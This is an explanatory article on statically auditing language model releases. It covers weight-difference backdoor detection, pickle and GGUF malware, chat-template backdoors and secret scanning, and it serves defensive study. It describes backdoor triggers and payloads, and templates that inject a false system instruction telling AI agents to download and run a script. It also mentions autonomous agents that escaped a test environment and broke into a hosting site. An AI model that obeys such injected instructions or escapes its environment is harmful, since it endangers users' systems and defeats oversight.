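# Static security audits of language models: training data, poisoning, backdoors and hard-coded secrets

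## What does it mean to audit a language model without running it?

In a static security audit of a language model, auditors examine the model's files, weights or training data without running the suspect model (the one under audit) on any input. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it writes in reply to a text. Auditors look for malicious code, leaked passwords, training data that the developer had no right to use, and behaviour that someone has hidden in the model. In a dynamic test, the tester instead runs the suspect model on inputs and observes its outputs or internal activity. Software security has long made the same distinction between reading a program and executing it.

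The main argument for reading a model's weights is that testing can miss misbehaviour that occurs only when a secret phrase appears. Tests whose inputs lack the phrase will find nothing, even though the weights that produce the misbehaviour are in the file. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) makes this point, but adds that it is only a reason to try static analysis and doesn't prove that it works better than testing. An auditor may also not want to run a model before knowing whether it can be trusted.

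### The parts of a release

Users usually get models with public weights from a repository, a folder of files on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files* lists the files for one model of about seven billion weights: four weight files totalling about 14 gigabytes, a 6.7-megabyte tokenizer file, a 680-byte configuration file, a licence, a short description and a few other small files. Nearly all of the release is numbers that nobody can check by eye, and different parts of it need different audits.

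| Part | What it holds | What a static audit looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The model's numbers | Code hidden in the file, traces of a backdoor, clues to the training data |
| Configuration | Settings such as the number of layers | Settings that point loading software to outside code, hard-coded secrets |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | Altered entries, clues to the training data |
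| Chat template | A small program that assembles each prompt | Instructions that do not belong there |
| Custom code | Python files for unusual models | Malicious code, hard-coded secrets |
| Adapter | A small file that modifies a larger model | Traces of a backdoor |
| Documentation | Licence, description, summary of data sources | Missing or false declarations |
| Training data | The texts and examples the model learned from | Poisoned documents, unlawful material, secrets |

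A hard-coded secret is a password, access key or login token that someone wrote into a file instead of keeping it in a protected store.

Custom code matters because loading a model can execute it. *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, a 2026 guide, shows that if a user sets one option in the loading command, the software downloads Python code from the repository and runs it.

The chat template is easier to overlook. A language model can only continue a sequence of text, so the template turns a conversation into one sequence, with markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two models derived from the same parent that use different markers. According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, the template can be in its own file, in either of two formats, or inside the tokenizer's configuration, so an auditor has to check all of these places.

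Training data is the part most often missing. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the strongest openly released models typically come without it. The Swiss project behind the paper is an exception. It publishes weights, intermediate checkpoints and training code, and lists every training dataset with its version and licence for anyone to download.

### Tokens, layers and the running vector

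The first Apertus release is a useful example of how a model works inside. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 131,072. The smaller of its two models, with eight billion weights, looks up each token in a table with one row per token (*Apertus*, 2025). Each row is a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, called the token's embedding.

The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention mechanism, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both mainly use weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers that turn one vector into another by multiplication. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model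 multiplies the sum by one more matrix, again with one row per token, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The next token it writes is usually one with a high score.

This last step gives an auditor some hope of reading weights as words. The auditor can compare anything a matrix adds to the running vector with the rows of the final matrix to see which tokens the addition makes more or less likely.

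### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

Few people train a model from nothing. They take a base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for some purpose. Where the auditor trusts the base model and holds its weights, the natural thing to examine is the change. If W is a matrix in the suspect model and W₀ the same matrix in the base model or another trusted reference, the weight difference is

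ΔW = W − W₀.

Most of ΔW, the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, reflects the ordinary task, and much of it is common to every fine-tune of the same base model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on it. The rankings for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. A large effect on a token therefore means little by itself. Auditors need reference fine-tunes, which are clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, to learn what a normal change looks like.

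Many fine-tunes arrive as a LoRA adapter. The method, from *LoRA* (2021), freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to the weights, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 entries, a rank-16 adapter has a 4,096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4,096 matrix A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained entries as rank × (inputs + outputs), which here is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 1/128 of the full matrix. An adapter usually changes many matrices in this way. One rank-16 adapter in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) modifies 196 of them, seven in each of the 28 layers of a small Qwen model.

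Auditors often summarize such a change by its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) turns (1, 2) into (5, 10), five times as long, and (2, −1) into (0, 0), so its singular values are 5 and 0. This second matrix acts along a single direction and equals the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 2), which makes it a LoRA change of rank 1. Similarly, a rank-16 change has at most 16 singular values above zero, however large the matrix. The detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a planted behaviour concentrates a change in few directions.

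### Backdoors and poisoning

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model to summarise customers' letters. Someone with access to the training examples slips in letters that mention a "violet harbour", each paired with a summary that recommends paying the claim. The finished model summarises ordinary letters well, but when a letter contains the phrase, the summary recommends payment regardless of the claim's merits.

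The hidden conditional behaviour is a backdoor. The phrase "violet harbour" is its trigger, the unwarranted recommendation is its payload, and slipping the examples into the training set is data poisoning. Poisoning and backdoors often go together, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing weights directly, and poisoned data can make a model worse in general without any trigger. A backdoor is also different from malware. Microsoft's description of its backdoor scanner separates tampering with a model's code, which can compromise the computer that loads it, from tampering with its weights, where the model has learned a harmful rule but there is no malicious program. Virus scanners address only tampering with code.

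### How to score a detector

The true positive rate is the share of bad items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. In Bulut's main experiment, the detector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, so its true positive rate was 85% and its false positive rate was 2.2%.

How much a false positive rate of 2.2% matters depends on how rare backdoors are. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a detector with that rate that caught 85% of backdoored models would flag 85 of the 100 bad models in a set of 100,000, along with about 2,200 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows the real proportion, and one in a thousand is only an assumption, but the example shows why anyone screening a whole repository should look at the false positive rate first.

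Many detectors produce a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a model counts as suspicious. The AUC measures how well such a detector works without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad model scores above a random clean one. If three bad models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the bad model scores higher in five of the six pairs of one bad and one clean model, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, but the auditor still has to pick it without knowing which models are bad.

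These figures hold for the attackers the researchers tried, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and tries to defeat it, may do much better. Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested one. Khilar did, and two kinds of adaptive attack defeated the method.

### Where "static" stops

The definition turns on the suspect model never processing an input. Three recent methods show how much that allows.

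The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reads an adapter's weights, multiplies matrices, computes singular values and returns a verdict. Both this detector and a scanner that searches a file's bytes for suspicious code are static by any standard. But loading a file with the usual software, instead of only reading it, may run code from the repository before the audit begins.

Khilar's method runs the trusted base model but uses only the weights of the suspect. To find out what each token looks like by the time it reaches a given layer, it passes every token in the vocabulary through the base model after each of five neutral openings. For a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, this takes about 246,000 runs, which finish in under fifteen minutes on one graphics processor and whose results can be reused for every later suspect. Khilar's rule is "no forward passes of the suspect", where a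 forward pass is one run of a model on an input, and the method is static under that rule. It depends on the base model, however, because a backdoor that the base model already contained cancels out in the subtraction and does not appear in ΔW.

Bulut's method comes closest to the line. Part of it takes the embeddings of 115 single tokens, feeds them to the feed-forward network of the last layer, once with the base model's weights and once with the suspect's, and compares the results. Bulut calls this static because no text runs through either model. That seems fair, since the suspect as a whole receives no input and writes no output. Still, a working piece of it does compute on vectors that the auditor chose, and the choice matters: the comparison can reveal a rule only where it affects one of those 115 tokens. Dynamic testing suffers from the same dependence on chosen inputs. The sensible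 place for the boundary is the whole model, so that evaluating one component counts as static provided the auditor discloses which component and on what. (A separate language model then reads the results and gives the verdict, which does not affect the question, because that model is not the suspect.)

A method that needs a model's weights is still dynamic if it runs the model. Microsoft's scanner, for example, requires the model's files but finds triggers by running the model.

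### Who holds what

A customer of an online service has none of the parts in the table and can test the model only dynamically, by sending text and reading the replies. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model has a little more. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the firm's logs, its standing instructions to the model and its connected document stores, but not the weights or training data. The firm can search its own files for secrets but cannot inspect the model.

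Anyone who downloads a model has its weights and the files around them, which are enough for most of the audits in the table. Methods that use ΔW also need the base model, and producing reference fine-tunes takes computing power. The developer normally has everything, including the training data.

Writers on auditing sort these positions into levels of access but disagree on the labels. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), black-box access means querying a system and seeing its outputs, white-box access adds weights and internal computations, and outside-the-box access covers code, documentation and data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put training data under white-box access instead. The meaning of "grey-box" varies even more: Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the deploying firm's logs and prompts, while in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI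 Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) it means a partial view of the model's internals. For a static audit, it is more useful to know which files the auditor has, and having full weights but no training data is very common.

Regulators can in principle demand more access than the public gets. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request access to a general-purpose model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Draft procedural rules also named model weights, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. For AI systems the law classes as high-risk, *Article 74* grants national authorities full access to training, validation and testing data where their task requires it.

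Outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). This access can determine what an audit finds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only an online interface did not. The paper also describes the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

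## Can a model's files carry malicious code?

Malicious code can be in the custom Python files that come with some models. It can also be in weight files, some of which run code as soon as a user loads them.

A model in a computer's memory consists of weight matrices, layers, settings and the links between them. Saving the model turns these into a sequence of bytes, and loading rebuilds the model from those bytes. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how popular machine-learning libraries save and load models. Some file formats only describe the model, while others contain steps for rebuilding it, and software that follows those steps may do whatever the file's author wanted.

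### Pickle, step by step

The best-known format of the second kind is pickle, which comes with the programming language Python. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, it is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. A pickle file is a list of short instructions that Python carries out in order. The instructions add items to and remove them from the top of a shared pile, called a stack.

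Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, illustrate this with a small invented library whose saved models name a function that reads weights from disk. Loading such a file goes roughly like this:

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the function read_weights_to_tensor | the function |
| Add text | Puts a file name on the stack | the function, "weights.bin" |
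| Make a tuple | Wraps the file name as a list of arguments | the function, its arguments |
| REDUCE | Takes both items, calls the function and puts the result back | the loaded weights |
| STOP | Returns the top item | empty |

This file is harmless, but pickle lets a file's author name almost any function installed on the user's computer. If the first instruction imports a function that runs operating-system commands and the second supplies a command, loading the file runs that command. A pickle can't contain new functions, but it can contain a program as text and call one of Python's built-in functions to run it.

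*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions by whether they import something, call it or alter an existing object. Ordinary models need all three kinds, so finding them in a file is not evidence of an attack.

In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure includes older models that people still download, so the difference doesn't measure a decline, but it does suggest that new releases use pickle much less. Still, Kellas and colleagues found fine-tunes of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file holding the training settings, and developers who convert a model to a safer format often leave the old copy in the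 repository. An auditor therefore has to check every file.

### Reading the instructions without following them

A disassembler goes through a pickle file and prints each instruction with its argument, without importing or calling anything. For the file in the table, it would print the function's name, the text "weights.bin" and the instruction to call it. Python includes a disassembler, pickletools, and its documentation recommends the tool for inspecting files from untrusted sources. Hugging Face uses pickletools to extract the imports from every uploaded pickle file. The site displays the imports next to the file and highlights suspicious ones, but warns that its lists are a best effort.

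The scanner then checks whether each import is acceptable. ModelScan, made by the security firm Protect AI, uses a list of forbidden imports. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted ones and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches.

A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that its writers did not think of. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete list is impossible in practice because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. Researchers have published many ways to evade static scanners. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested four of these scanners on 29 published variants, and none caught them all.

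To build its list of permitted imports, Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories and found that most use the same few imports. The company allowed only imports that cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further or start another round of unpickling. In the company's own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The company made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean files.

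A permitted list also blocks harmless models made with less common libraries. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, blocks any import outside a short list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and the loader would have blocked at least one model in 219 of them. Some libraries switch it off so that their models will load. To avoid blocking harmless models, the tool in *PickleBall* analyzes a library's source code to work out which imports its models need. It loaded 201 of 252 clean models, against 157 for the weights-only loader, and both blocked all 84 malicious ones.

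Even a perfect list of names would not settle every case, because some functions have both harmless and malicious uses. YOLO image-recognition models rebuild themselves using Python's getattr function, which fetches part of an object by name, but attackers can use it too. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless, and most were YOLO fine-tunes. The team's scanner, DITTO, therefore checks what a file does with each import. It follows the instructions symbolically, recording risky calls without making them, and passes the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like ordinary rebuilding.

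### How often the scanners are right

Ali and Case ran several tools on the 336 files (252 clean, 84 malicious) that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Qin and colleagues used 1,051 files (959 clean, 92 malicious), including the same 336 with one relabelled as clean. The table gives true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR). For the two restricted loaders, refusing a clean model counts as a false positive. The weights-only figures come from Kellas and colleagues.

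| Tool | Method | TPR, 336 files | FPR, 336 files | TPR, 1,051 files | FPR, 1,051 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 89% | 6% | 92% | 5% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 94% | 6% | 100% | 29% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 2% | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and known flaws | 98% | 36% | – | – |
| Weights-only loader | Permitted list | 100% | 38% | – | – |
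| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 100% | 20% | – | – |
| DITTO | Use of each import | – | – | 100% | 0.7% |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 56% | 0% | – | – |

The rates for the larger set leave out files that a scanner failed to read. ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of the files in that set. If the malicious files among those count as missed, its true positive rate drops from 92% to about 83%.

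Fickling caught 2% of the malicious files in one study and 99% in the other, though most of those files were the same. Ali and Case report that it could not open PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions, while Qin and colleagues got a verdict on nearly every file. The difference must come from the version or the way each team ran it. Both teams also found that it flagged almost every clean file, compared with 1% in Trail of Bits' own test. Qin and colleagues blame a default list that permits only a few built-in functions, so they probably didn't use the company's machine-learning list. Before relying on a scanner, users should test it in their own set-up on models they know to be clean.

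DITTO has the best figures, but they come from its own developers' benchmark and depend on which language model it uses to reach a verdict. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano and made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

ModelShield, Ali and Case's dynamic tool, loads and runs a model in an isolated environment and records the system calls the model makes. It flagged no clean files but missed 37 malicious ones. Of those, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, such as only printing a message. Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Ali and Case recommend using both static and dynamic tools, since a static scanner can catch code that never runs during the test.

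These test sets contain far more malware than a real repository does. The four static scanners together flagged 565 models among 10,000 real uploads. Ali and Case inspected the flagged models by hand and found that only eight (1.4%) were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

The number of flagged models is therefore a poor measure of the amount of malware. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million Hugging Face models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and describes a scanner from the security firm JFrog that analyses any code it finds to reduce false alarms.

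### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file holds only tensors, which are grids of numbers such as weight matrices, and a header that describes them. The format has no instructions for importing or calling anything. Kellas and colleagues consider it secure and cite independent security audits.

But a file of numbers needs other software to define the model's layers and put the numbers in place, and that software may come from the same repository as the weights. The chat template is also separate from the numbers. The numbers can carry a backdoor, and researchers showed in 2021 that the least significant digits of the weights can store malware, although another program has to extract it before it can run.

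Formats that avoid pickle are not all equally trustworthy. Digregorio and colleagues studied formats that store a complete model, including its layers, and have advertised security features. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library that describes a model's layers in JSON, a text format for data. They also surveyed users and found that labels like "safe mode" led them to trust the settings. For a safetensors file, a reviewer can confirm that the file is in that format, whatever its name, and that there is no pickle copy beside it that the software might load instead.

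### Custom model code

Unusual models need custom code in the form of Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms, including Hugging Face. It searched for security weaknesses with three static analysers and for known kinds of malware with a set of text and byte patterns.

A repository may also contain scripts for the user to run by hand. In May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. A Python file in the repository downloaded and ran a program that steals data from Windows computers (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). A scan of the weights alone would have missed this file. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within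 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy. It also lists six more repositories with a similar file.

A reviewer should first compare the publisher's name with the developer's official account, then read every script, including any that the description tells the user to start. The reviewer should look for code that downloads files, launches other programs, turns scrambled text into code or accesses anything outside the model's folder, and check configuration files for settings that bring in outside code. (This reading may also turn up passwords and access keys, which need separate search methods.) A suspiciously small weight file can also reveal an attack. One malicious model in the study by Ali and Case was presented as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was 10.2 kilobytes. Users had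 downloaded it 108 times in three days.

### Chat templates

The chat template assembles every prompt, so whoever writes it decides what text the model reads. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) points out that the template runs after any filter that inspects the user's message, so the filter doesn't check what the template adds.

If the software runs the template without enough restrictions, the template can execute commands on the computer. Elliott lists several such flaws, including one from 2024 in a popular Python package for running models. Many programs prevent this by using a restricted engine. Even in those programs, a template can add hidden instructions to the prompt, delete the operator's safety instructions or rewrite the user's words.

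A chat template can be altered to change a model's behavior only under a condition, such as a phrase in the message or a date. This gives the model a backdoor without changing its weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested this on 18 models and four programs for running them. According to Elliott, the trigger cut the models' accuracy from 90% to 15%, or made them produce the attacker's web links more than 80% of the time, while ordinary prompts gave normal answers. Hugging Face's automated scans did not catch the altered templates.

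Static review has a clear advantage over testing here, because anyone can read the condition in the template. The reviewer looks for:

- sentences that the template itself contributes to the conversation, especially instructions or web links
- conditions that depend on the date or on particular words in a message
- branches that drop or change messages or tool descriptions
- invisible characters, which show up only in the file's raw bytes.

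Elliott considers a byte-for-byte comparison with a known good copy the only reliable way to catch a single line added to a template. The reviewer has to take the template from the downloaded file, since the hosting site may display a different one.

### GGUF files and the Malspark scan

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use GGUF, a single-file format. The file starts with a header, followed by metadata (including the tokenizer settings and the chat template), a table of the tensors and the weights. GGUF has no instructions like pickle's, but according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, anyone with ordinary file-editing tools can change the template without retraining the model.

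An attacker can also append data to the end of the file. The table of tensors determines where the weights stop, and the usual programs ignore anything after that point. A reviewer can detect the extra data by comparing the file's actual length with the length the table implies. If the weights begin at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be about 4,006,000,000 bytes long. If it is 700,000 bytes longer, it contains something the model does not use, even if the reviewer cannot tell what that is. The safetensors loader makes the same check and rejects a file that its tensors do not fill exactly.

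Attackers have used both hiding places. On 26 November 2026, the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title somewhat overstates the number of victims, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and someone who downloads a file may never run the program inside.

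One uploader, Mir2k, had published two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last tensor. The program did nothing there at first. Days later, Mir2k changed the templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command for the user to copy. Running it would extract and start the program. The other uploader's template inserted a false system instruction when a trigger phrase appeared. The instruction was aimed at AI agents that can run commands, and told them to download and run a script.

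Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, but it is a minimum. All five are GGUF files with malicious templates, some of them with a program attached. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, mostly in pickle and related formats, among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, or about one in 2,600. It found 105 more among 224,164 models by 19 August. These counts are also minimums, because they include only the models that ModelShield caught. Among static scanners, ModelScan caught 12 of the first 41, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38.

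The Malspark scan also reflects a single day. Hugging Face had already removed some malicious repositories, including the fake Privacy Filter, and others may have appeared since. Düzgün describes two other hiding places in GGUF files that worked in laboratory tests but had not been found in real attacks. The scan checked for malware and malicious templates, so a model with a backdoor in its weights would have passed.

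### Additions to the architecture

Some formats, such as ONNX, which is used to move models between programs, store the network's design as a computational graph alongside its weights. The graph lists operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and records which results each operation uses. *ShadowLogic* (2025) shows that an attacker can add a branch to the graph that changes the model's output when the input meets a condition. The attack doesn't change the weights, so comparing them with the original weights would not reveal it.

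An attacker can also misuse legitimate operations in a model's graph. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has operations that read files or connect to a network, and researchers have built models that use them to leak files or open a command line. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) notes that scanners looking for known suspicious functions can miss these attacks. Flagging the operations themselves doesn't solve the problem. In the tests by Ali and Case, two scanners warned about some of these attacks but gave the same warnings for clean models that contained the same operations.

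The reviewer therefore needs to know what the graph should look like. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes comparing the suspect graph with a reference graph and examining every difference. Extra branches, conditions that depend on the input's content, and operations that touch files or the network all need an explanation. Without a reference, the reviewer can still read the graph, but will find it much harder to tell an unusual design from a malicious one. This review is mostly unnecessary for a safetensors model with a standard design, because a trusted library supplies the graph.

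### Hashes and signatures

An audit is only useful if the deployed file is the one the auditor examined, so this needs checking. For example, an auditor who approved the templates in Mir2k's models in the first days would have approved something different from what later users downloaded.

To check that a model's files haven't changed since the audit, the auditor records a cryptographic hash of each file, and the operator computes it again before deployment. A hash is a short number computed from all the bytes of a file, and changing even one byte gives a different number. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. The recorded hashes have to cover the whole release, because a hash of the weights doesn't reveal a change to a template in a separate file. They also have to cover any files fetched later. One speech library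 that Kellas and colleagues tested loaded a second pickle file when the model was already running.

A hash does not show who made the file. To show that, the publisher signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Hugging Face lets users sign their uploads this way, but according to its documentation, a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety. *ShadowLogic* reports that the documentation for the main program for running ONNX models, by contrast, includes no built-in way to verify or sign a graph.

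*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a position paper, goes further, proposing that developers attach verifiable claims about how they trained and released a model, and that an automatic gate check these claims before admitting the model to an organization's systems. Such records would make it easier to trace a bad model to its source, but they depend on what the developer knew. If a company unknowingly fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples and then signed it, every hash and signature would still pass verification.

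## How are hard-coded secrets found?

The files that a reviewer reads for malicious code may also contain working credentials. Most of these are API keys, strings that a program sends to an online service to identify the account it is using. Anyone who copies a key can use the account, and may be able to run up a bill, read a private database or replace a model that other people download.

### Where credentials turn up

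Developers often write a key into a file because that is the quickest way to get a program working. *Exposure Report*, published by the cloud-security firm Wiz in November 2025, covers the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. Of those with a presence on the code-hosting site GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. The keys were in Python files, notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) and configuration files.

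Configuration files for AI agents are a newer source of hard-coded secrets. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Of these, 2,117 worked when the company tested them. Secrets end up in these files partly because many setup guides show the key written directly into the file.

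A repository also keeps its earlier versions. If a developer uploads a key and then deletes it, the key disappears from the current files but remains in the history and in other people's copies of the repository. In a deleted copy, Wiz found a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. One company with a leak had no public repositories, so the secret was presumably in an employee's or contributor's own account.

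Auditors can also search hosted applications. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope and found 3,418 different hard-coded tokens in 4,846 of them. Most were in source code, but hundreds were in container images, which package an application with all the software it needs. Developers build images on top of other images and inherit their contents. The image of an official Replicate application contained its team's own Hugging Face token, which also appeared in the images of 76 other applications.

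Credentials in system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, are harder to spot. Someone who wants a model to use a service may write the password into a sentence. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that existing detectors, which look for secrets in code, do not cover instructions in ordinary language. A chat template can contain a default system prompt, so the template also needs to be checked for credentials, wherever it is stored.

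### How a secret scanner works

A scanner first unpacks archives and images and, if the user asks, retrieves earlier versions of a repository. It then searches the text for strings that match known key formats. The pattern for each format specifies the opening characters, the permitted characters and the length. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* that Google's keys begin with "AIzaSy" and that DeepSeek's typically have 35 characters.

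Patterns cause few false alarms, but somebody has to write one for each issuer, and new AI companies appear faster than new patterns. A dangerous key can also match the same pattern as a harmless one. Google's key for embedding a map, which is meant to be visible in a web page, starts with the same characters as the key for its Gemini models, which costs the owner money if a stranger uses it. GitHub blocks uploads of many kinds of secret, but it lets Google API keys through because of this ambiguity. According to Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), 51.8% of the working credentials in a huge collection of public code were of kinds that GitHub does not block by default.

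For keys without a known format, scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string made up of character c, and the sum covers each different character once. The word "password" has eight letters, of which s occurs twice and six others occur once, so

H = (2/8) × log₂(8/2) + 6 × (1/8) × log₂ 8 = 0.50 + 2.25 = 2.75.

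The invented key "q7Zt2mXv9Kb4RwLq8HnT" has 20 characters, of which q occurs twice and 18 others occur once, so

H = (2/20) × log₂(20/2) + 18 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 = 0.33 + 3.89 = 4.22.

Length explains part of the difference, because a string of eight characters cannot score more than 3. But "counterrevolutionary", which is also 20 characters long, scores only 3.45, so a threshold of 4 would separate the key from both words.

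Entropy measures only how evenly a string uses its characters, so it can't reliably separate secrets from other strings. A SHA-256 hash, written as 64 hexadecimal digits, typically scores about 3.8, and a real key of 32 hexadecimal digits typically scores about 3.6. Any threshold low enough to catch that key will also flag most hashes, and model repositories contain many hashes and random identifiers for files, versions and training runs. The scan will also miss weak passwords made of ordinary words, because they score low.

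Scanners therefore combine entropy with other clues, such as a variable called "api_key" just before the string. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study that combined patterns with an entropy filter and found secrets in over 100,000 GitHub repositories, with a stated accuracy of 99.29%.

Finally, the scanner can send the key's issuer a harmless request that uses the key. If the issuer accepts the request, the key is live. This check rules out hashes and expired keys. It is still part of a static audit because the suspect model is given no input, but it may mean logging in with a stranger's credential, so an auditor needs to establish first whether that is legal.

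A key that fails the check may still be dangerous. Nobody outside a company can test the password to its internal database, and a private encryption key may have no issuer who can confirm that it is valid. GitGuardian calculates that a team that acted only on verified secrets would miss 46% of the secrets GitGuardian rates as critical. GitGuardian assigned those ratings itself and sells detectors for secrets that can't be verified, but its reasoning is sound.

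### What the scans have found

Most of the large counts come from companies that sell secret scanning. Leon's *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (2025) and Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (2026) are both by employees of Truffle Security, which makes the open-source scanner TruffleHog. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) reports a scan of Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site.

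| Source | Material searched | Secrets | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | 2.67 billion web pages from December 2024 | 11,908 | Working keys |
| Ayrey | All public Hugging Face datasets, 187 million files | 221,303 | Working keys |
| Truffle Security | 224 million public GitHub repositories | 543,699 | Keys working in July 2026 |
| The Hacker News | 7.25 million public Gitee repositories | 26,400 | Working keys |
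| GitGuardian | 1.94 billion public GitHub uploads in 2025 | 28.65 million | Anything its detectors identified as a secret |
| Gu and colleagues | 972,546 hosted AI applications | 3,418 | Tokens a scanner detected |

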